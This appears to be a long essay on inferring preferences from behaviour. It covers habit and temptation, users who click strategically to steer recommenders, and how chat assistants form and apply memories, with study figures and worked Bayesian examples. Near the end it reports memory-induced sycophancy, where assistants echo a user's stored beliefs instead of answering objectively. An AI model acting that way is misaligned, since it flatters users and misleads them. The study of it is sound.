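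This agreement is weaker than it looks. The paper gives the 54% a margin of error of 7 points, but that is one standard error for 50 people. A 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. It still shows that many people don't simply count visits. People also seem to need some background before they think of temptation. In another experiment, 120 people first saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. Other participants, who saw no such history and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

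Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment for testing such models. The coffee study gives a good reason for this, since people who overlook habit in others would rate a model lower for correctly detecting it. The 2016 model has no habit term, so it could not detect habit. If a person keeps buying doughnuts, the model can explain this only by her tastes, temptation, false beliefs or noise.

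Temptation and habit can both make someone eat a doughnut she would rather not have eaten, but they respond differently to change.

| What changes | Someone who is easily tempted | Someone with a doughnut habit |
|---|---|---|
| She passes a doughnut shop for the first time ever | May go in | Has no habit yet |
| The doughnuts stop tasting good | Walks past | Keeps going in for a while |
| She passes an equally good shop in a strange town | May go in | Is less likely to go in |

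Inexperience and habit affect choices differently. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who starts out choosing badly and improves with practice. Her later choices are better evidence of what she wants, whereas for someone forming a habit the early choices are better evidence, because she made them before repetition had much effect. An observer who sees a person settle on one option therefore needs some idea of whether she was learning or forming a habit.

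### Time spent and what users want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply the idea of temptation to online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. If the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, the guest may eat even more than he wanted to. The host could probably refill a bowl of salad without causing this problem.

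In their model, an impulsive side of the user goes on to the next item whenever the present one is tempting enough. Otherwise a thoughtful side decides whether to stay. What the thoughtful side wants counts as what the user wants. After each item, it still wants more with probability q, while the impulsive side carries on regardless with probability p. An item the user wants is worth v to her, and she could have gained W by spending the time elsewhere. If she visits at all, then on average

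items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views after she would rather have stopped.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. On one platform, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so she views 10 items, wants all of them and gains 10. On another, q is 5/6 and p is 0.8. She again views 10 items but wants only 6 of them, so she gains 6 − 4 = 2. A platform can't tell these cases apart from the length of her visits. If the second platform makes its items more tempting, raising p to 0.85, her visits grow to 11.7 items while her benefit falls to 0.3. If p reaches 0.875, visiting would leave her worse off, so she stops altogether. The platform would see her visits lengthen until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make her happy, so the failure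 comes from mistaken inference rather than greed.

The model probably makes visits too easy to interpret. It assumes that a user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back must be benefiting. But opening an app can itself be a habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up.

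Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in 2020 that measured habit and self-control separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. To measure habit, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants used social media 39% less than the control group, or about 56 minutes less a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 12 minutes less a day, or about 8%. One would expect this if social media use is habit-forming, although some participants may have discovered that they preferred using it less.

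To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for their own apps. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which someone who never regretted her use would have no reason to do.

Allcott and colleagues then used both results to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. Habit contributes to this figure because giving in today makes people use more tomorrow, but the figure is not the share of use that is habitual, since it would not include a habit of doing something people are happy to do. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

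The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, and reweighting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimate larger. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos were so common, so the figure may well be different now. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and viewing times disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Even if that is true, the 31% estimate implies that people would keep most of their social media use if they had perfect self-control. Time spent is therefore some evidence of what users want, but a platform needs other evidence to tell which part of that time they would give up.

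A recommender could learn from choices such as the time limits, as well as from viewing time. The limits took effect the day after people set them, so people chose them before the temptation arose. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people pay little attention to how their present use will affect their later use, so such choices are likely to reveal less about habit.

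## Reading recommender logs when users act to shape them

Habit and temptation make viewing time hard to interpret even when users never think about the recommender. But many users choose what to click partly to influence what it shows them next. Their clicks are then signals to the recommender as well as a means of getting content.

Suppose a woman would enjoy a cat video by one unit, but believes that clicking on it will fill her feed with cats and make the next week worse for her by two units. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, someone who enjoys the video equally but ignores the effect on her feed clicks with probability 73%. For the woman, clicking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so she clicks with probability 27%. Someone who dislikes cat videos by one unit and never thinks about the algorithm also clicks with probability 27%. A platform that assumes clicks depend only on how much people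 enjoy the video will infer that both dislike cat videos.

### The music-player experiment

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategic user as one who tries to maximise her total enjoyment of all the recommendations she expects to receive, given how she thinks the algorithm works, whereas a naive user considers only the current item. So if people are strategic, they should behave differently when their beliefs about the algorithm change, and when they learn that their behaviour will affect later recommendations.

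To test this, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. They told a third group only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. In fact, the player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

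| What participants heard | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes matter more (compared with no information) | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time matters more (compared with no information) | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| You will get recommendations (compared with no such promise) | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

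Participants who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently because they were sifting through songs to give the algorithm more to learn from. Those who heard that listening time mattered seemed to vary theirs more from song to song, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

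People were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the message about listening time made them press the like button less even though it didn't mention likes. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, which fits less well with the theory that people were trying to improve their own recommendations. Participants may have brought habits from other platforms. Those with no recommendations to gain had also heard that their behaviour would show what people like, so they may have been trying to inform the researchers.

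Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classed 47% of the answers as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough, because the sorting varied a lot over ten runs and the question suggested examples. The participants' own accounts are more informative. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of the same artist. A third left the room with music they disliked still playing so that the algorithm couldn't pigeonhole them.

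*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be "relatively limited". The experiment is good evidence that people will adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but it can't show how often they do this on platforms that explain little about their algorithms. A user may not even intend a like to shape their own feed. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies users who deliberately distort their ratings to benefit other people.

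### Training one algorithm on another's logs

If behaviour depends on what users believe about an algorithm, the same click can mean different things in different logs. Suppose a listener enjoys half the songs she hears. When she believes the algorithm uses likes, she clicks "like" on 60% of the songs she enjoys and 20% of the others, perhaps to support a favourite band. When she believes it uses only listening time, she clicks "like" on 30% of the songs she enjoys and 2% of the others. The probability that she enjoyed a song she clicked "like" on is therefore 75% in the first case and 94% in the second. A model trained on logs from the second case would overestimate how likely a like is to indicate enjoyment if a platform used it in the first.

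The same problem affects tests of new algorithms. If a new recommender gets more likes than the old one, the platform will normally adopt it. Cen and colleagues point out that users may like the new suggestions less and be pressing the like button more often to steer the recommender towards better ones.

Even a temporary change can affect what a recommender learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among users in the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, and learned from their response to the reminders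 that they liked such videos. The platform assigned users at random, so there is solid evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in what users saw and did. The case shows how a recommender can keep using behaviour from a situation that no longer exists, even if no one was signalling.

### Who pays when a group has to exaggerate

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models the first days on a platform as a signalling game. The platform commits to a rule for turning early viewing into a later feed, and a new user who knows the rule then decides what to watch. A naive platform assumes that people watch what they like. In equilibrium, each user's viewing is the best response to the rule, and the rule is the best one for the observed viewing under that assumption.

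In their example, a platform shows new users majority, mainstream and minority videos equally often. Suppose majority viewers like all the majority videos, 90% of the mainstream ones and none of the minority ones. Minority viewers like 90% of the mainstream videos, 90% of the minority ones and none of the majority ones. Watching a video is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't. The early phase is short, with one video on average, and the later feed matters twice as much. The platform gives the minority feed to anyone who has watched a minority video or nothing at all, and the majority feed to everyone else. A minority viewer then has these options:

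| What she watches early | Early enjoyment | Chance of the minority feed | Later enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she likes | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Only the minority videos she likes | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| All minority videos, liked or not | 0.27 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.07 |

She does best to avoid mainstream videos, although she likes them as much as the minority ones. Haupt and colleagues give the last row as her equilibrium behaviour, but under the rule they state, the second row is slightly better, because she already gets the minority feed with an empty record. Watching videos she dislikes would benefit her if the platform gave that feed only to people who had watched a minority video. Her chance of getting the feed would then rise from 26% to 28%, so she would gain 0.044 from the better chance and lose 0.033 from watching the videos. Some real users report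 doing this. One respondent to the researchers' survey interacts with the right kind of content "even if I don't really love the content of that specific video".

Minority viewers therefore give up half their early enjoyment to be recognised. They also lose out later because the platform never learns that they like mainstream videos. If they all watched what they liked, the platform could show mainstream videos whenever it couldn't tell which group a viewer belonged to, and minority viewers would average 0.60 + 1.80 = 2.40. No minority viewer can get this result alone, since watching a mainstream video makes her look like the majority. Majority viewers lose nothing early on because they watch what they like. In this example, though, 53% of them happen to watch nothing in the short early phase and get the minority feed by mistake.

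All this happens even though the platform and its users have exactly the same goal. The person and robot in the paperclip game also shared a goal, but the robot had only one person to understand. On the platform, what a click means depends on what all the other users are doing.

Signalling can also help both the user and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a viewer who avoids clicking on comedy videos that she enjoys but that are unusual for her. Her clicks are then a less complete record of what she likes, but she gets better recommendations and the platform also gains.

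### Deliberate feedback through ordinary actions

Recommender research usually divides feedback into explicit, such as a rating, and implicit, such as a click from which the system infers a preference. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, 25 of them aged 18 to 25, and found that this division missed much of what the users were doing. The researchers split implicit feedback into intentional, where the user acts to influence the feed, and unintentional, where she doesn't.

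Apart from using feedback buttons, the most common way people intentionally shaped their feed was by ignoring or swiping past posts, which 20 people mentioned. Nineteen started a new search to change their feed, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using a platform or switched to another. One talked loudly about a topic in the hope that the app was listening. By comparison, 21 used the "Not interested" button.

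Li and colleagues then counted how often people linked each kind of feedback to a purpose.

| Kind of feedback | Times mentioned | To shape the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 35 | 31 |
| Intentional implicit | 58 | 44 |
| Unintentional implicit | 105 | 5 |

People mostly used explicit controls to get rid of inappropriate content (10 of 12 mentions), and ordinary actions to get more variety (24 of 29). These are counts of what people brought up in interviews, so they don't measure what share of swipes are meant to influence the recommender.

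The interviews show why a log isn't enough to tell why a user acted. The same person might search to find something out or to change her feed. One woman looked up exam centres and then received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested", because she worried that the button would keep them from people who needed them. A platform could easily interpret her not pressing the button as mild interest.

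### What the remedies cost

A separate control, such as a "Not interested" button, lets a user watch one thing and ask for another. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls using automated accounts with identical viewing histories. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The accounts that used the button had watched each video before pressing it, so the button outweighed the view. In a larger test with three topics, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs.

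The button takes some effort to reach, since TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. Its effect also may not last. Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts skip a topic for 200 videos and then start watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, these accounts soon saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Such relapses were less common among accounts that had used the button. A return to watching may mean that someone has changed her mind, or that she has given in to a temptation she had asked the platform to remove. If she has used the button to reject betting videos, the platform should probably require more than a few views before treating them as wanted.

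Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms can use explicit feedback without worrying that users are acting strategically, because users don't have to give up anything they enjoy to press a button. The Blink-182 fan is a counterexample. A thumbs-up is a message, but it may be about the genre rather than the song. A chat assistant has an advantage because its user can add "this is for a friend" to a request.

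Private sessions let people watch things without affecting their feed. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 30% said they would watch more kinds of content in a private mode. Some wanted to explore, and others were avoiding videos that would "clog" their feed. But private sessions give the platform less evidence about what people like, so later recommendations may be worse. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had turned personalisation off altogether, and all three turned it back on because the feed was much less relevant. Haupt and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which the platform promises to ignore only users' behaviour on content that nearly everyone likes. That would remove the minority viewers' reason to avoid mainstream videos, if they believed the promise.

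A platform can also ask users about their interests directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown to randomly chosen users, about how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rule predicted a match, it was right 48.3% of the time, while a model trained on the answers was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. However, surveys interrupt users, collect very few answers from each, and overrepresent people who bother to reply. Meta tries to correct this bias by weighting the answers.

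The wording of the question matters too. Someone can say that a video matches her interests without revealing whether she watched it to steer her feed. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether users intend to return to the platform, but a person may expect to return out of habit. Li and colleagues suggest asking "Want to see less of this content?" after someone repeatedly swipes past a topic. This question comes closer to asking what the swipes meant, though they haven't tested it.

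The remaining option is to leave the interface alone and change the model, by adding a signalling term to the noisy-choice rule:

P(act | preferences, beliefs about the algorithm) ∝ exp(β × [enjoyment now + expected gain from later recommendations])

This is the calculation the woman with the cat video made. It requires no effort from users, and Haupt and colleagues show that a platform that anticipates signalling can do at least as well as one that doesn't. But the platform would need accurate estimates of how common each set of preferences is, and most of its data already contains signals. It would also need estimates of what users believe about the algorithm, which varies widely. A simpler approximation is to treat minority groups as somewhat larger than they appear in the data, so that their members have less need to exaggerate, but the platform will then misclassify more of the majority.

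A platform could estimate the signalling term by repeating the music-player experiment on its own users, telling randomly chosen groups different true facts about what its algorithm uses. Without such a test, researchers could use the term to explain away almost any click that the model did not predict.

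## Deciding what an assistant should remember from a finished task

An assistant with a memory tends to store its conclusions about a user rather than a log of what the user did. After helping someone plan dinner, it may write a note such as "User is vegan". In later conversations the model has access to the note, but not necessarily to the requests behind it. A recommender's designers can reinterpret a misread click from the log, but the assistant has to decide what the requests meant when it writes the note. If it mistakes the goal of one task for a lasting preference, it can repeat the mistake every time that person asks for a recipe.

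### False memories and misplaced ones

An assistant can record something false about the user, often because it mistook a task for a preference. It can also record something true and use it where it doesn't apply, which is called over-personalization. Deleting the memory solves the first problem. To fix over-personalization, the assistant needs a better way to judge when to use the memory, since deleting it would throw away something useful.

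Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, describes a false memory in ChatGPT's profile of him. He had talked to ChatGPT about holidays in Thailand and Turkey while choosing between them. He went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey, but the profile listed both as places he had visited in 2025, with overlapping dates.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes ChatGPT using a memory where it didn't belong. He gave it a photo of his dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay", which he hadn't asked for. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before, which was true. The same memory also spoiled his test of how well a model could work out where a photo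 was taken. He realised that the model could get his town from earlier chats, and had to start again.

Willison then got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which described him as a keen birdwatcher "with a particular fondness for pelicans". The summary also mentioned many conversations about pelican migration and local wildlife, so ChatGPT apparently hadn't based this description on a few silly requests alone, and Willison didn't say it was wrong. He said he had other interests too, and conceded that the model showed "quite good taste" in what it kept. He objected mainly to losing control, because he didn't want dogs in pelican costumes to influence his work chats.

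Some complaints involve both errors. In a post that Blockchain News dates to 25 March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that a single question from two months earlier can keep coming up as if it were a deep interest of his, and described the models as "trying too hard". One question is weak evidence of an interest, and even a real interest doesn't belong in every conversation.

### How assistants form memories

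ChatGPT saves most memories without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, 65 of whom had saved memories. Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit instruction about memory. The researchers found these instructions by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests like "from now on, keep it short", but this probably doesn't change the overall result much.

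Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well each memory followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since people also ask such questions for a friend or a party playlist.

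These ratings are reassuring about invented facts but less so about preferences. If someone asks for vegan recipes and the assistant writes "User wants vegan recipes", the note matches her words, but a month later it will look like a standing preference. This could affect many memories, because GPT-4o classed 781 of the 2,050 as recording something the user wanted. Earlier memories also counted as evidence in the ratings, so a mistake ChatGPT had already saved could be used to support the same mistake later. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, since the average was 4.25 out of 5 with the user's whole history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

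OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that goes through past chats in the background and keeps an up-to-date summary. One aim is to prevent outdated memories, such as the one in Khemani's list that still had him on his way to Bengaluru when he was in San Francisco. The new system is meant to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This should help with trips that took place, but it could make Khemani's other problem worse. If a user drops a plan without telling the assistant, the system could later record a trip that never happened.

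Anthropic's assistant, Claude, now saves memories during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September doesn't need to add "remember this". By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion, but users can choose to include them, for example so that Claude allows for a gluten allergy when planning meals.

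OpenAI and Anthropic both let people limit where a memory applies. Willison had asked for memory that stays within a project (a group of chats about one piece of work), and OpenAI released this three months later. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that chats in such a project can't refer to chats outside it, and chats outside can't refer to those inside. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says each project has its own separate memory, but another copy of the guidance says Claude can use project memories elsewhere unless the user turns this off. Anyone who relies on a project to keep memories of a task inside it should therefore check the setting.

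In either product, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the memories that came from it. A memory can therefore outlast the only evidence that it came from a one-off task.

### What three recipe requests show

Suppose a user asks for three vegan recipes in one week. She may be vegan, or she may have a vegan guest coming to stay. She may also be following a leftover routine, for instance because she used to cook for a vegan housemate and still searches for recipes in the same way. With invented numbers, the assistant can compare these explanations using Bayes' rule:

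| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of the three requests | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is vegan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0150 | 0.295 |
| A vegan guest is visiting | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.394 |
| A leftover routine | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0150 | 0.295 |
| Anything else | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |

The requests make it about six times as likely that she is vegan, but the probability is only 0.30. If the assistant wrote "User is vegan" every time it saw this pattern, the note would be wrong for seven users in ten.

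More requests in the same week wouldn't help much, because one guest could explain them all. A request a month later would be more useful. Suppose she has a 0.8 probability of making it if she is vegan or following a routine, and 0.02 otherwise. The probability that she is vegan then rises to 0.49. It can't rise much further no matter how many recipes she asks for, because the requests are just as likely if she is following a routine, as with the morning coffees at the kiosk.

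One sentence from her can do much more. Suppose that after the first three requests she adds, "I don't eat meat." If she would say this with probability 0.5 if she is vegan and 0.001 otherwise, the probability that she is vegan rises above 0.99:

0.0150 × 0.5 / (0.0150 × 0.5 + 0.0358 × 0.001) = 0.995

where 0.0358 is the sum of the other three products.

However, this result depends on the table not listing vegetarians separately. They don't eat meat either, but the table puts them under "anything else", where almost nobody is assumed to say "I don't eat meat". Suppose 5% of users are vegetarian but not vegan, and that such a user would make the three requests with probability 0.05 and say "I don't eat meat" with probability 0.5. The probability that the user is vegan is then only 0.85, while the probability that she is either vegan or vegetarian is still above 0.99. The assistant should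 therefore write "User doesn't eat meat", which is what she told it, and not "User is vegan".

### When to store, limit, ask or forget

Whether 0.30 is enough for a note depends on what the note would be worth. Let p be the probability that the preference is real. Storing it gains B if it is real and loses H if it isn't. The assistant can also ask the user, which costs her c in time and annoyance. If her answer settles the matter, the average values are

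storing = p × B − (1 − p) × H

asking = p × B − c

forgetting = 0

Suppose B is 4, H is 6 and c is 1. H is larger than B because a false note could narrow her recipe and restaurant suggestions for months before she noticed.

| What the assistant has seen | Probability that she is vegan | Store | Ask | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | 0.05 | −5.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Three requests in a week | 0.30 | −3.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
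| Another request a month later | 0.49 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Three requests and "I don't eat meat" | 0.995 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The last row uses the original four explanations. Asking is better than forgetting when p is above c/B (0.25 here), and storing is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/H (0.83). So the assistant should forget below the first threshold, ask between the two, and store without asking above the second.

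The assistant can decide separately what to remember for the project. If the recipes are for Saturday's dinner, the note "recipes for this dinner should be vegan" is right if she is vegan or cooking for a vegan guest, which has a probability of 0.69. A wrong note would also do less harm in the project, because she would soon see the effect and the note would lapse after Saturday. The assistant can therefore keep this note in the project even when it isn't sure enough to save anything about her in general. If she is in the middle of cooking and the burden of a question is 2 units instead of 1, asking has a value of −0.8, and the assistant should keep only the project note.

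Higher stakes should make the assistant quicker to ask. Suppose remembering a nut allergy is worth 100 units and the other numbers stay the same. The assistant should then ask when the probability of an allergy is between 1% and 83%, and store the allergy without asking above that. The upper threshold doesn't change, because the assistant also gets the benefit of remembering a real allergy if it asks first. If the assistant can't ask, it should store when p is above H/(B + H), which is 60% for the vegan note but only about 6% for the allergy.

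These sums leave out privacy, which is a good reason not to store health information without permission. But under Anthropic's default, Claude forgets some of the facts most valuable to remember. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice where the user can turn on the setting that allows it. This is a way of asking permission, although it covers all sensitive topics at once.

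Khemani also wants assistants to ask more. His profile contained two trips with overlapping dates, and he thinks a well-designed product would have asked which one he took. However, someone who finishes ten tasks a day won't want ten questions about what to remember. An assistant could wait until the answer matters, and ask "Should this be vegan too?" the next time she wants dinner ideas. The question would then bother her less, and she might never need to answer it.

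The assistant has to keep the evidence as well as its interpretation so that it can ask the user about it later. "Asked for three vegan recipes in one week in May, reason unknown" is a clumsier note than "User is vegan", but a later model can combine it with whatever the user says next.

### Knowing when a true memory applies

Suppose the assistant has correctly noted that a user likes music with a strong rhythm, and she asks for something to help her sleep. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, use this example to describe three kinds of assistant. A non-personalized one ignores the note. A literal one adds any note that resembles the request, and may recommend fast tracks. A pragmatic one also considers how someone with her tastes would have worded each request she might be making:

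P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant infers from her note an 80% chance that she wants a strong rhythm whenever she asks for music, and a 20% chance that she wants something calm. Suppose also that she would ask for help sleeping with probability 0.01 if she wanted a strong rhythm, and 0.3 if she wanted something calm. If she does ask for help sleeping, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for a strong rhythm and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for something calm, so the assistant should be about 88% sure that she wants something calm.

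Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, RPEval, to test whether language models make this kind of judgment. Each basic item pairs a request with a stored preference. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, offer suggestions based on it alongside general ones ("support"), or let it determine the answer ("dominate"). The researchers generated 8,255 items with the help of a language model, had people check over a thousand of them, and kept 953 as the final test. These are the shares of correct answers:

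| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

GPT-5 scored 0.12 on preferences it should have ignored, well below the one-third expected from picking among the three answers at random. This suggests a strong tendency to use any preference it was given, rather than just confusion, even though it was instructed to check whether the preference applied. When given several preferences at once, it judged 39% of them correctly and got the whole set right for only 2% of requests, compared with 93% and 73% for people.

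Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results don't support this very well, because Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models, had the lowest score. All four models are also now old.

The researchers turned the formula into a procedure called RP-Reasoner. For each thing the user might want, the model generates the request she would have made. It ranks the possibilities by how close these requests are to what she wrote, and again by how plausible the possibilities are given her stored preferences. It then picks the one with the lowest combined rank. The reader of Grice's reference letter reasons in much the same way.

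On requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly 24.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best of the simpler prompts. Feng and colleagues call this a 258% gain, which is accurate but makes a score of 24% sound better than it is. The average severity of errors fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 on a 0-to-5 scale.

They also tested it on cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong, and report that it resolved about 80% of them. By the stricter standard of handling every preference correctly, the figure was 73%. A plain prompt reached 48%, so the method accounts for only part of the improvement. A prompt that reminded the model to check whether each preference applied reached only 13%. The method seems to help because it makes the model compare specific alternatives, which a general warning doesn't do.

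RPEval tests how models use preferences, not how they record them. Each item treats the stored preference as true, so a model could get a perfect score and still write "User is vegan" after three requests for vegan food on behalf of a guest.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two ways memories can do harm. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of someone's life affects an answer about a different part. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model agrees with a belief recorded in its memories of the user when it should have given an objective answer. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

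These figures don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also counted a combination as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. If the three answers are independent, a rate of 53% could mean as few as 22% of individual answers were bad. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 70%, so the scoring rule isn't the main source of that problem.

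The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same items.

| | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o avoided most leakage, but it also missed about half of the helpful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all of them without leaking much. One common kind of leakage was applying the user's traits to somebody else. For example, a vegan who asks what to cook for her father's birthday could get a vegan menu even if her father loves steak.

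Pulipaka and colleagues tried to solve the problem by showing models fewer memories. When they included only memories whose wording was close enough to the request, the strictest setting reduced leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is almost the same as having no memory. Using another language model to choose the memories reduced leakage to 31% and raised missed memories from 19% to 27%, but it hardly changed sycophancy. This makes sense, because a user's belief about a topic is usually relevant to a question about it. The model has to treat that belief as the user's opinion and not as evidence. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 38 people's conversations by researchers at MIT and Penn State, which also found that memory makes chatbots more likely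 to tell people what they want to hear.

Users don't reliably prefer answers that draw on their memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, one with the person's memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions about using memories, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged more personalization, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

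The averages combine models with different results. With ordinary instructions, people tended to prefer the personalized answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but chose Gemini's unpersonalized answers about twice as often as its personalized ones. The study also used only questions for which memory substantially changed the answer, so it doesn't cover the many cases where memory makes little difference.

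Automatic judges chose personalized answers much more often than people did. Among pairs with a clear favourite, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for a GPT-5.2 judge and 81% for another widely used kind of scoring model. A company that trains its assistant to score well with such judges will probably get more personalization than its users want.

Ignoring memories isn't safe either. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether 16 systems could recall a preference when asked and then act on it when it mattered. Even the best acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they recalled, and they did worst on health and therapy. In one example, an assistant learns of a peanut allergy from an email it helps polish, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

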